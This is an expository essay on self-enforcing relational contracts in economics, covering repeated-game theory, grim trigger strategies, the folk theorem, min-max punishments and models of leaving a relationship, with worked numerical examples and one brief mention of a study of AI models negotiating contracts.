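# Self-enforcing relational contracts: credible punishment, choice of equilibrium and the rule that leaving ends the contract

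## Promises without a court: repeated games and credible plans

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep without a court to enforce it, because each gains more from continuing the relationship than from cheating. Firms have such agreements with suppliers, and employers have them with workers. Economists study them with the theory of repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. Watson (2021) writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts combine external enforcement, by judges and other third parties, with self-enforcement, where the parties act as agreed because it suits each of them.

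A buyer orders a component and promises the supplier a bonus for good work. Both can tell good work from bad, but neither could prove the difference to a judge. Lawyers would hesitate to call this promise a contract. The standard American definition, which MacLeod (2006) takes as a starting point in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, covers promises for which the law provides a remedy if they are broken. In this case, a court could not tell whether the buyer had broken the promise.

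If the two deal only once, the promise is worthless, as Malcomson (2010) shows in *Relational Incentive Contracts*. The buyer first commits to a base payment, which a court will enforce because it does not depend on quality. The supplier then chooses the quality, and better quality costs more to produce. Last, the buyer inspects the goods and decides whether to pay the bonus. With no later dealings to protect, the buyer does not pay it. The supplier expects this and delivers the lowest quality, for which the buyer would not want to pay anything. Since each side has something better to do elsewhere, no base payment would make both willing to trade.

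If the buyer and seller expect to deal again, a buyer who withholds the bonus saves it once but may lose good work from then on. Most of the theory is about calculating when that loss is large enough to keep the buyer honest.

### From business practice to game theory

Lawyers described these arrangements before economists modelled them. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Buyers and sellers routinely exchanged order forms with contradictory small print on the back, filed them and went ahead with the deal. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," a purchasing agent said. A packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its own orders from 1953 and found that three quarters had produced no agreed terms or no binding contract. In 1956 the share was still about 60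 per cent. Seven people said their firms regularly used a type of supply contract that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin, and none of them thought it mattered.

Macaulay attributed much of this to sanctions outside the law. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers. Some buyers sent their suppliers report cards. The sample was narrow (nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery), and Macaulay called the findings preliminary.

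In the 1970s the legal scholar Ian Macneil placed contracts on a range from discrete to relational. His 1974 example of a mostly discrete contract is a purchase of petrol at a motorway service station, where the parties have no other dealings. At the relational end, the parties work out terms as they go along. Whitford (1985), in *Ian Macneil's Contribution to Contracts Scholarship*, found that other scholars had largely accepted this point about timing but largely ignored Macneil's second point, that people in long relationships also care about things other than wealth, including the relationship itself.

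Economists generally left that second point out too, partly on purpose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assumed that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty itself. This harsh assumption makes the test stricter, because a promise that holds between such people does not depend on their goodwill.

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) had already described how each party decides alone whether to continue. A party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from going on. Klein and Leffler applied the same reasoning to firms that promise a quality their customers cannot check before buying, such as the taste of a hamburger. At a competitive price, which only just covers the cost of good quality, a firm will cheat even if cheating one customer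 means that all of them learn of it at once and never come back. The firm earns nothing on future honest sales, so it loses nothing by forfeiting them. Customers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality. Firms stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

That was a theory of markets, in which a firm's reputation with all its customers enforces its promises. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, moved the argument inside a single firm, where the employer's reputation among its own workers matters instead. Bull treated the unwritten agreement between worker and employer as an equilibrium of the game they play after hiring. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, modelled such agreements as perfect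 equilibria of a repeated game. They credited the game theorist Robert Aumann with the underlying idea that an equilibrium of a game is a self-enforcing agreement.

### What makes a plan credible

The stage game is the game the parties play once each period. In the simplest repeated games, everyone sees everything that happened in earlier periods, and the record of past play is called a history. A strategy is a player's complete plan for what to do after every possible history, including histories that should never occur if everyone follows their plan. With two players and two actions each, more than a million histories are possible after ten periods.

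The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. It reflects impatience, and also, as Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, point out, how stable the relationship is. Someone who is perfectly patient but sees only a 30 per cent chance of dealing with the other party again has a δ of 0.3. A payoff of x in every period, starting now, is worth

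x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1−δ).

Multiplying a discounted total by (1−δ) gives a per-period average, which is easier to compare with stage-game payoffs. A player's continuation payoff is the discounted value of the payoffs they expect from the next period on.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. This requirement is too weak for repeated games, because it only rules out profitable deviations from the path that play actually follows. A player loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. For example, a supplier could threaten to shut its own factory if a bonus failed to arrive, and the buyer could pay every time for fear of the closure. The two strategies might well be best replies to each other, even though the supplier would never carry out the threat.

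Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define it as a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, where a subgame is the rest of the game after some history. The players must therefore want to follow the plan after a breach as well as before one. In the theory of relational contracts, "self-enforcing" means exactly that no player gains by departing from the plan after any history.

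The one-shot deviation check avoids having to test every strategy against every alternative, which would be hopeless. It is enough to check, after each history, whether a player could gain by departing from the plan in the current period only and returning to it straight afterwards. If no such departure is profitable, no longer or more complicated one is either. Discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing, so if some elaborate departure were profitable, a version of it lasting only finitely many periods would be too. In the last period in which that version leaves the plan, the player gains nothing by departing, by assumption, and can drop that step without loss. The same argument removes the step before it, and so on back until no departure remains, so the finite version could not have been profitable.

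### A prisoner's dilemma without a last period

The usual first example is the prisoner's dilemma. Here the supplier cooperates by doing good work, and the buyer cooperates by paying the bonus. Suppose for simplicity that each acts before seeing what the other has done. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
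| **Buyer defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

If the players repeat the game without end, they can adopt the grim trigger strategy, which is to cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected and to defect forever after any defection by either player. This strategy sorts all possible histories into two kinds, those without a defection and those with one, so the one-shot deviation check has only two parts.

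Suppose first that somebody has already defected. The plan then has both players defect forever. A player who cooperates for one period gets 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing afterwards, so neither player wants to deviate. Each player's defection is the best reply to the other's, which makes the punishment credible.

If nobody has defected yet, a player who follows the plan gets 3 in every period. A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 4 + δ/(1−δ) in total. Following the plan is at least as good when

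3/(1−δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives

3 ≥ 4(1−δ) + δ,

and so δ ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.5, defecting brings an average of 2.5 per period against 3 for cooperating, and the plan holds. At δ = 0.2 defecting brings 3.4, and it collapses.

The threshold is the one-period gain from defecting (4 − 3 = 1) divided by the difference between the defector's payoff and the punishment payoff (4 − 1 = 3), or one third. A larger gain from defecting raises the threshold, so the players must be more patient to cooperate. If the lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be 2/4, or one half.

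This works only if there is no last period that both players can foresee. If they know that the tenth round is the last, both will defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. But then nothing in the tenth round depends on what they do in the ninth, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this problem, MacLeod and Malcomson assume that their firm and worker live forever. However, as Fahn and his co-authors note, experimenters have known since the 1950s that players often cooperate in the early rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end. One explanation is that each player thinks the other might have different preferences from those in the table, which can make it worthwhile to cooperate until the end is close.

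### How low a punishment can go, and how much it can support

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, introduced the kind of punishment used here, a permanent return to the equilibrium of the stage game. If the players are patient enough, this punishment can support any outcome that gives every player more than that equilibrium does. A harsher punishment might support more outcomes, but it cannot push a player's payoff below the min-max payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible.

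In the example the min-max payoff is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does. The trigger strategy already holds a defector to that payoff, so when δ is below 1/3 no plan can keep both players cooperating in every period. In other games a player's min-max payoff is lower than their payoff in any equilibrium of the stage game, and holding them to it may reduce the punishers' own payoffs so much that they would rather not punish.

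A party's outside option is what it gets per period after leaving the relationship. Malcomson's buyer might make the component in-house, and the supplier might use the spare capacity to serve another customer. The outside option differs from the min-max payoff, which depends on what others can do to someone who stays. The prisoner's dilemma above has no outside option, since neither player can leave. In most commercial relationships either side can leave, and will do so if it faces a punishment worse than its outside option.

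The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, is the general result on which payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player version covers every pair of average payoffs that the players can reach in the stage game, by mixing between outcomes if necessary, and that gives each player more than the min-max payoff. For each such pair, if the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly those payoffs. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. Rasmusen (1992) points out that other versions of the theorem exist because authors formalise "equilibrium", "outcome" and "many" differently.

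The folk theorem does not predict which plan the buyer and supplier will follow, because their game has many equilibria. Cooperating forever is an equilibrium if they are patient enough, and defecting forever is one at any discount factor. With enough patience, they can also sustain a lopsided plan in which both cooperate in odd periods, but in even periods the supplier does good work and the buyer pays no bonus. This plan gives the buyer about 3.5 per period and the supplier about 1.5, which the supplier accepts because the alternative is 1. Efficiency does not single out one plan either, because permanent cooperation and the lopsided plan both yield a higher total payoff than permanent defection, and the buyer and supplier rank those two plans differently.

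The choice of equilibrium can matter a good deal. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model of a labour market, unemployed workers and firms with unfilled jobs can remain unmatched, even though a self-enforcing contract would leave both better off, because neither side believes the other would keep its part of the agreement.

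## Writing the relationship as a game in which either party can leave

In the prisoner's dilemma, the buyer and supplier could not pay each other, go to court or leave. A model of a relational contract has to allow for all three. The modeller must decide who moves when within a period, what each party sees, which payments a court will enforce, when a party may leave and what both receive afterwards.

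### The order of moves

In a 2023 retrospective on their employment model, MacLeod and Malcomson restate it in terms of a purchaser and a supplier. The first three steps of each period are those of Malcomson's one-off deal, and the fourth lets the parties separate:

1. The buyer commits to a base payment, which a court will enforce.
2. The supplier chooses the quality of its work.
3. The buyer sees the quality, makes the base payment and decides whether to add a bonus.
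4. Either party may end the relationship.

In the prisoner's dilemma each side has to trust the other. Fahn and colleagues point out that when payments vary with performance, it can be enough for the party making the payments to be trustworthy. If the supplier is confident of a bonus that covers the cost of good work, it has a reason to do good work now, whatever it thinks about the future. The buyer pays last, so cooperation then depends on whether the buyer will pay.

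Step 1 doesn't need a court if the buyer makes the base payment at the start of the period instead of promising to pay it later.

In their original 1989 paper, MacLeod and Malcomson put the decision to leave at the start of the period. The worker decides whether to offer to work, the firm decides at the same moment whether to employ the worker, and employment goes ahead only if both agree. Moving this decision to the end of the period changes little, because nothing happens between one period's bonus and the start of the next period. The first period is an exception, because the parties are then also deciding whether to enter the contract at all. MacLeod and Malcomson proved that the parties can sustain the same outcomes whether they decide together or one after the other.

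Because the parties decide at the same time whether to stay, the buyer's decision has no effect if the supplier walks out. Walking out too is then always a best reply, even when both would gain by staying. MacLeod and Malcomson therefore require more than subgame perfection and rule out any strategy for which some alternative does at least as well whatever the other party does, and better in some cases. Dropping this requirement would not add to the outcomes that the parties can sustain.

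### What the parties see and what a court can enforce

In an example from Fahn and his co-authors, a firm sees a security guard asleep on duty. If nobody else saw it, the firm cannot write an enforceable contract that docks the guard's pay for sleeping. Watson calls information "commonly observed" if all the parties have it and "verifiable" if the court has it too. Relational contracts matter most when information is commonly observed but not verifiable.

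In MacLeod and Malcomson's employment model, a court can verify only what the firm has paid and whether it employs the worker. An enforceable contract can therefore fix only a minimum wage during employment and a severance payment when employment ends. The severance payment may be negative, in which case the worker pays the firm.

The worker and the firm both know who ended the employment, but a court cannot tell, because either party can disguise it. A firm that wants a worker to leave can make the job so unpleasant that the worker quits, and a worker who wants to leave can behave badly enough to be fired. Severance pay therefore cannot depend on who ended the employment, and the contract cannot fine a party for leaving.

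Quality and bonuses belong to what Watson calls the internal part of the contract, which the parties must enforce themselves. Watson avoids the more common word "informal" because many agreements that no court would enforce are detailed and in writing. The internal part is a plan for the quality, base payment and bonus in every period of the relationship.

### Three ways to leave

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, treats leaving as a refusal to trade for one period. At the start of each period one party offers terms and the other accepts or declines. If they do not trade, each takes its outside option for that period, and they face the same choice in the next. The rules do not make separation permanent, so to part for good the parties need a plan in which they refuse to trade in every later period, and refusing must be a best reply each time. Levin assumes that the parties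 always remain available to each other and that their outside options do not depend on how they treated each other.

In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, by contrast, walking away ends the contract for good. Each party then receives a default payoff, a single figure for everything it expects from then on. The modeller does not have to describe what happens after the separation, but must take its value as given when working out what the contract can achieve. The figure can include the prospect of a contract with somebody else, or even a new contract with the same partner.

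The 2023 version separates a party's default payoff after cheating from its default payoff if the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to anyone's performance. The two could differ if, for instance, word of the cheating got around. When MacLeod and Malcomson turn to the labour market as a whole, they set both payoffs equal to what a party would get by leaving the market altogether.

The third approach comes from *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988), which models wages between a worker who dislikes risk and a firm that does not mind it. The market wage varies randomly. The worker would accept a lower average wage for a steadier one, so both can gain from a long-term agreement. Either can break the agreement without penalty and trade at the market wage instead. The worker is tempted to leave when the market wage is high, and the firm when it is low.

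Fahn and his co-authors set out the worker's choice as an inequality. Let W be the agreed wage, w today's market wage and u the worker's utility from a wage. The worker breaks the agreement whenever

u(w) − u(W) > δ(V − M),

where V is the discounted utility the worker expects from the next period on if both sides keep the agreement, and M is what the worker expects from the market. The left side is today's gain from leaving and the right side is the later loss.

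Suppose, for example, that the market wage is 1 or 9 with equal probability in each period, and that the worker's utility is the square root of the wage. The market wage then gives the worker an average utility of 2, the same as a steady wage of 4, but costs the firm 5 on average. Any steady wage between 4 and 5 therefore makes both better off on average.

An agreed wage of 4.41 gives the worker a utility of 2.1. When the market pays 9, the worker gains 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 today by leaving and loses 0.1 on average in every later period. Those later losses are worth 0.1 × δ/(1−δ) today, so the worker stays only if δ is at least 0.9. The firm is most tempted to leave when the market wage is 1. It can then save 3.41 by hiring a replacement, but it gives up an average saving of 0.59 in every later period, so it keeps to the agreement if δ is at least about 0.85.

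If the parties are less patient than this, they can still keep an agreement by letting the wage move a little. Thomas and Worrall found that in the best self-enforcing contract, each market wage has a range of contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves just far enough to get back into it. Contract wages therefore vary less than market wages.

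If the contract were enforceable, the usual remedy would be for a court to make a worker who left pay the firm its loss, which is the difference between the market wage and the agreed wage. That would cancel the worker's gain from leaving. But Fahn and his co-authors note that the usual legal default in employment lets either side end the relationship at will and owe nothing. Only the difference between V and M then keeps the worker from leaving, and it can shrink to zero in a market where a new partner is easy to find.

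In this model, a party breaks the agreement by leaving. Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, spell out the timing in a more general version. Both parties see the state of the economy, and either may quit before any work is done. Once the worker has produced the output, the firm cannot refuse to pay. In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, a party can cheat first, by doing poor work or withholding a bonus, and the other responds by leaving. The temptation is therefore different too. In the wage model it is a better price elsewhere, while in the supply model it is saving the cost of good work or keeping the bonus.

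The wage model also assumes that both parties can trade on the market straight after a breach, on the same terms as anyone else. It assumes that the worker can't save or borrow, because otherwise the worker could smooth out changes in income without the firm's help. The 2007 version allows for a cost of quitting, which both parties bear whoever leaves. This cost makes the contract easier to sustain because it lowers what each party can get by leaving.

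### The buyer and the supplier in numbers

The rest of the analysis uses an example with the four steps above. Good work is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the supplier 4, while poor work is worth nothing and costs nothing. Each party has an outside option of 1 per period. Under the exit rule, once either party leaves, the contract ends and both take their outside options from then on.

If the supplier does good work, the two together earn 10 − 4 = 6 per period, compared with 2 if they part. The difference of 4 is the surplus, which is what they earn together beyond the sum of their outside options.

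Suppose first that they deal for a single period, with a base payment of p. Because the deal is one-off, the buyer would pay no bonus and the supplier would do poor work. The supplier would get p from trading and the buyer would get −p. The supplier will take part only if p is at least 1, and the buyer only if p is at most −1, meaning that the supplier pays the buyer to accept useless components. No base payment satisfies both, so they don't trade and they forgo the surplus of 4.

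Now suppose they deal indefinitely and plan that in every period the buyer pays p, the supplier does good work and the buyer adds a bonus b. If either departs from the plan, the relationship ends at the close of that period. While the plan holds, the supplier earns p + b − 4 per period, which is p + b − 5 more than its outside option. The buyer earns 10 − p − b, which is 9 − p − b more than its outside option. Each will take part only if it earns at least its outside option, so the total payment p + b must lie between 5 and 9.

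The supplier decides first. Good work costs it 4, but it brings the bonus and keeps the relationship alive. The supplier works if

b + [δ/(1−δ)] × (p + b − 5) ≥ 4.

By the time the buyer decides, it already has the good component and owes the base payment in any case. Paying the bonus costs it b and preserves its future gains. The buyer pays if

[δ/(1−δ)] × (9 − p − b) ≥ b.

A larger bonus, with the total payment held fixed, makes the supplier more willing to work but the buyer less willing to pay the bonus. MacLeod and Malcomson's original conditions for the two parties have the same form, with one extra term for severance pay. Severance paid to the supplier makes it less afraid of losing the relationship, and so less willing to work, but it makes the buyer more willing to pay the bonus, since refusing would mean paying severance.

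Suppose the total payment is 7, so each party gains 2 per period over its outside option. At δ = 0.6, those future gains are worth 3 to each party. The supplier works if the bonus is at least 1, and the buyer pays the bonus if it is at most 3. A base payment of 5 with a bonus of 2 is therefore self-enforcing, and so are many other combinations.

They could even do without a bonus. With a base payment of 8 and δ still at 0.6, the supplier gains 3 per period over its outside option. Those future gains are worth 4.5, more than the 4 it would save by doing poor work. The buyer has no promised bonus to withhold. The equivalent in employment is an efficiency wage, which is set high enough that workers fear losing the job.

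At δ = 0.4 and a total payment of 7, each party's future gains are worth about 1.33. The supplier wants a bonus of at least 2.67, but the buyer will not pay more than 1.33, so the plan fails. Changing the total payment would help one party and hurt the other. Adding the two conditions together, the first step in solving the contract, shows whether any total would work.

### What happens after a breach

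Both conditions compare keeping to the plan with breaching it, so neither can be written down until the plan specifies what follows a breach. Suppose the buyer and supplier had agreed only on quality and payments, and would carry on as before if the buyer withheld a bonus. The buyer would then lose nothing by withholding it, so it would never pay the bonus, and the supplier would stop doing good work.

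Levin's game allows a milder penalty than separation, because the parties can stop trading for a while and then resume. Suppose the base payment is 5, the bonus is 2 and δ = 0.6. If withholding the bonus leads to one period without trade, the buyer loses a gain of 2 one period from now, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 today. That is less than the bonus, so the buyer keeps the money. Over two periods without trade it would lose 1.92, which is still slightly too little to deter it, and over three about 2.35, which is enough. Deterring the supplier takes a suspension of the same length. Poor work saves it 4 but forfeits the bonus of 2, so it too must stand to lose at least 2 later. Under the exit rule each party loses 3, the most that any length of separation can impose here.

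The plan must also cover situations it is meant to prevent. MacLeod and Malcomson specify what the worker and firm do if one of them has cheated and neither has left. The worker puts in no effort from then on, and the firm pays only the legal minimum. Without this, nobody could check whether leaving is a best reply, because the payoff from staying would be undefined.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use the same construction in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a study of AI language models that negotiate and carry out supply contracts. In the paper, two parties repeat a contract indefinitely and follow the grim trigger strategy. Both comply in equilibrium if they are patient enough, and the threshold for δ has the same form as in the prisoner's dilemma. Sajja and colleagues assume that mutual defection is credible and that every violation is detected.

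Violations often go undetected. For example, careful work might usually, but not always, produce a good component, and the buyer might see only the component. The supplier then knows how carefully it worked, but the buyer does not. This makes subgame perfection a weak test, because a subgame can begin only at a point where both parties know everything that has happened so far. After the supplier's first hidden choice, there may never be such a point again. Subgame perfection then requires little more than equilibrium in the game as a whole, so it can fail to rule out empty threats, such as a supplier's threat to close its own factory.

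For this reason Levin uses perfect public equilibrium. The public history is the record of what both parties have seen, which includes offers, payments and the quality of the components but not the supplier's effort. Each party's plan may depend on the past only through this record, and after every possible record the two plans must form a Nash equilibrium from then on. A supplier who cut corners last month but happened to produce good components must therefore follow the same plan from now on as one who took care and has the same record. Watson credits Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) with the general method for calculating what players can earn in such equilibria.

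## Testing a punishment: why min-max strategies may not form an equilibrium

In the examples so far, carrying out the punishment was always the punisher's best choice at the time. Harsher punishments usually reduce the punisher's own payoff, so a modeller has to check that the punisher would carry them out.

The harshest possible punishment is a min-max strategy. The buyer's min-max strategy against the supplier is the one that leaves the supplier with the lowest payoff when the supplier makes its best reply. The buyer's own payoff plays no part in this definition, so a strategy that would bankrupt the buyer still qualifies if no other strategy leaves the supplier with less.

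### An action that hurts both sides

Suppose the buyer and supplier in the prisoner's dilemma each have a third action, H (for "harm"), such as paying lawyers to obstruct the other's business. Playing H gives a player −1 whatever the other does. A player facing H gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. As before, each cell lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects | Supplier plays H |
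|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −1, −1 |
| **Buyer defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Buyer plays H** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Defecting is still the best reply to every action, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of a single round. But the min-max payoff falls from 1 to 0. With its best reply, the supplier gets 4 if the buyer cooperates, 1 if the buyer defects and 0 if the buyer plays H, so H is the buyer's min-max strategy. The buyer cannot lower the supplier's payoff further by randomizing, because the supplier can always get at least 0 by defecting.

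Now suppose the two players plan to cooperate, and that if one defects, the other plays H forever. A defector gets 4 once and at most 0 in every later period, an average of at most 4(1−δ). This is no more than the 3 from cooperating if δ is at least 1/4. The threat of permanent mutual defection works only if δ is at least 1/3, so less patient players could cooperate under the harsher threat.

The two strategies are best replies to each other, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin prove the weaker, Nash version of the folk theorem with this kind of threat. But the plan is not subgame perfect. After a breach, the punisher would get −1 in every period by carrying out the punishment, but at least 0 in every period by defecting, however the other player responded. Patience makes no difference, because defecting is better in every period.

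Having both players use H for ever also fails, because each would get −1 per period but could get 0 by defecting while the other continued with H. Threatening more H would not deter this, since both players already face H for ever. In equilibrium, both the player who punishes and the player being punished must get at least their min-max payoff.

### Punishing the punisher

An obvious remedy is to threaten the punishers as well. In the 1970s Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, built equilibria this way for games without discounting. The other players min-max a deviator just long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating, and then everyone returns to the original plan. If a punisher refuses to take part, the others min-max that player long enough to make refusing unprofitable, and the same rule applies to anyone who refuses to join that punishment or any later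 one.

With discounting, the chain of punishments can fail. Take δ = 0.5 in the game with H, and suppose the supplier defects to gain 1. A single period of H is enough to deter it, because getting 0 instead of 3 in the next period means a discounted loss of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. During that period the supplier defects, as its best reply to H, and the buyer gets −1. The buyer could get 1 by defecting too, so it gains 2 by refusing to punish. It would lose only 1.5 from one period of H in return, but 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 from two, so the supplier must be willing to play H for two periods.

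The supplier's threat to punish the buyer isn't credible. If the supplier carries it out, it gets −1 for two periods followed by permanent cooperation, which is worth −1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0 in total. If it refuses, it gets 1 immediately, and nothing the buyer does afterwards can push it below 0. No further threat can therefore make the supplier punish the buyer. This means the buyer won't punish the supplier, so the supplier has no reason to cooperate in the first place.

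A player loses more by punishing than by being punished. Compared with cooperation, a player using H loses 4 per period and the target loses 3. More patient players can still make the chain work in this game, because when δ is at least 2/3, a single period of H is enough at every step. But in an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the punisher gets −2 per period while holding the target to 0, and the folk theorem covers some outcomes that such a chain cannot sustain at any δ below 1. Each punishment has to be harsher than the one before. Without discounting, players can always achieve this by making the punishment longer, but with discounting, the extra periods soon lie so far ahead that they add almost nothing.

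### One period of harm, then cooperation

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain with a single shared punishment. After any deviation, the players min-max each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment restarts.

In the game with H, let the punishment last one period. Both play H once and then cooperate for good. The average payoff to each player, counted from the start of the punishment, is

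(1−δ) × (−1) + δ × 3 = 4δ − 1.

A player who defects when both should be cooperating gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. In the next period it gets −1 instead of 3, a loss of 4, and its later payoffs are unchanged. A player who defects during the punishment also gains 1, because it gets 0 instead of −1. The punishment then restarts, so in the next period the player gets −1 instead of 3, again a loss of 4. Both cases give the condition 4δ ≥ 1, so the plan works whenever δ is at least 1/4.

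At δ = 0.3 the punishment is worth 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 on average. The one-shot deviation check then covers six cases, three actions in each of two situations:

| Situation | Action | Payoff this period | Average from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Cooperate (the plan) | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperation | Defect | 4 | 2.86 |
| Cooperation | Play H | −1 | −0.64 |
| Punishment | Play H (the plan) | −1 | 0.2 |
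| Punishment | Defect | 0 | 0.06 |
| Punishment | Cooperate | −1 | −0.64 |

A player who defects during cooperation, for example, gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.86. The planned action is best in both situations, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The threat of permanent mutual defection would not sustain cooperation here, because δ is below 1/3.

No plan can keep both players cooperating in every period when δ is below 1/4. No punishment can push a defector's payoff below 0 in later periods, so a defector averages at least 4(1−δ), which is then more than the 3 from cooperating. The threat to play H for ever, which nobody would have carried out, needed the same discount factor, so requiring a credible punishment does not raise the discount factor needed here. Fudenberg and Maskin later gave general conditions for this in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990),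 and showed how to compute a discount factor above which every Nash equilibrium payoff is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff.

The short punishment is credible because cooperation follows it. Each player accepts −1 because refusing would restart the punishment and postpone the return to 3. Since both players punish and both suffer, this threat deters both from deviating, and no further punishment is needed.

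A longer punishment is not necessarily better. If both play H for T periods before cooperating again, the punishment is worth 4δᵀ − 1 to each player, and neither will go through with it if that is less than 0, the min-max payoff. At δ = 0.3, two periods of H would be worth −0.64, so each player would rather defect. At δ = 0.5, two periods are worth exactly 0. At δ = 0.55, two periods are worth 0.21 and three would be worth less than 0, so this kind of punishment can no longer hold a deviator to exactly 0. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, finds the same problem in a similar game and explains that it arises because punishments must last a whole number of periods. As δ approaches 1, the lowest payoff that such a punishment can impose approaches the min-max payoff.

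### Three or more parties

Sharing the punishment may be impossible in a group of three or more, such as an employer and several workers, because there may be no set of actions that holds all of them to their min-max payoffs at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the other players min-max the deviator for a limited time, then reward each punisher, but not the deviator, with a slightly higher payoff per period from then on.

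A small reward can be enough because it lasts forever, while the punishment is temporary. Suppose punishing lowers a player's payoff by 4 per period for five periods, a total loss of at most 20, and the reward is 0.1 per period afterwards. When the punishment starts, the reward is worth about 9.5 if δ = 0.99, which is too little to offset the loss, and about 99.5 if δ = 0.999, which is more than enough.

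This solution requires raising the punishers' payoffs without raising the deviator's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee that this is possible by requiring the set of average payoff combinations that the folk theorem covers to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the plotted set must be a solid body rather than a flat sheet or a line.

A three-player example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Each player chooses one of two actions, and each gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

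To see why, let a be the lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium. Whatever the players do in its first period, including choosing at random, two of them must lean the same way, in the sense that each picks the same action with a probability of at least 1/2. The third can pick that action too and get 1 with a probability of at least 1/4. Afterwards that player gets no less than a, because the rest of the plan is also an equilibrium. Therefore

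a ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δa,

which means that a is at least 1/4. The players cannot threaten anyone with less, since every punishment falls on all of them equally and so does every reward.

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) shows that the dimension condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are never just the other's on a different scale. If two players always want the same things, nobody can threaten one of them with something worse than what it suffers while punishing the other. If every pair differs, the players can design a future for each deviator that the deviator likes less than the futures designed for the others. The paper also proves that the folk theorem fails without this condition in a large class of games. The theorem needs neither condition when a buyer and a supplier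 deal only with each other.

### Punishments that use chance

H is a single action, so the other player can see whether the punisher has used it. But many min-max strategies are mixtures, where the punisher picks at random among several actions. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if the two coins show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent can hold that player to an average of 0 by tossing the coin, whereas always showing heads would let the player win every time.

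When a min-max strategy requires the punisher to randomise, the other players see the resulting action but not how the punisher chose it. If one action in the mixture gives the punisher a higher payoff than the rest, the punisher will choose it every time and claim it came up by chance. Earlier work mostly avoided this problem by assuming either that players could observe each other's randomising or that nobody randomised.

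Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by adjusting the rewards that follow the punishment. A punisher whose actions happened to give a higher payoff during the punishment gets a correspondingly smaller reward afterwards. Every action in the mixture is then equally good for the punisher, who is therefore willing to randomize as the plan requires. If a punisher takes an action outside the mixture, the others can tell, and they punish that player. With only two players, an action with a lower immediate payoff instead brings a small chance that both will stop min-maxing each other and switch to an equilibrium of the stage game.

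The proof is sound, but its strategies are demanding for the punishers. They must randomize among actions with exact probabilities even though they are indifferent among those actions, and everyone must keep track of what each punisher chose.

### One punishment for each player

The plan with H responds to every deviation in the same way, whatever it was and whenever it happened. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that in games with simultaneous moves, one punishment path for each player is always enough, as long as players choose their actions without randomising. A plan therefore doesn't need a different punishment for every deviation after every history, which would mean infinitely many punishments. With the path the players intend to follow, a game with n players needs only n + 1 paths.

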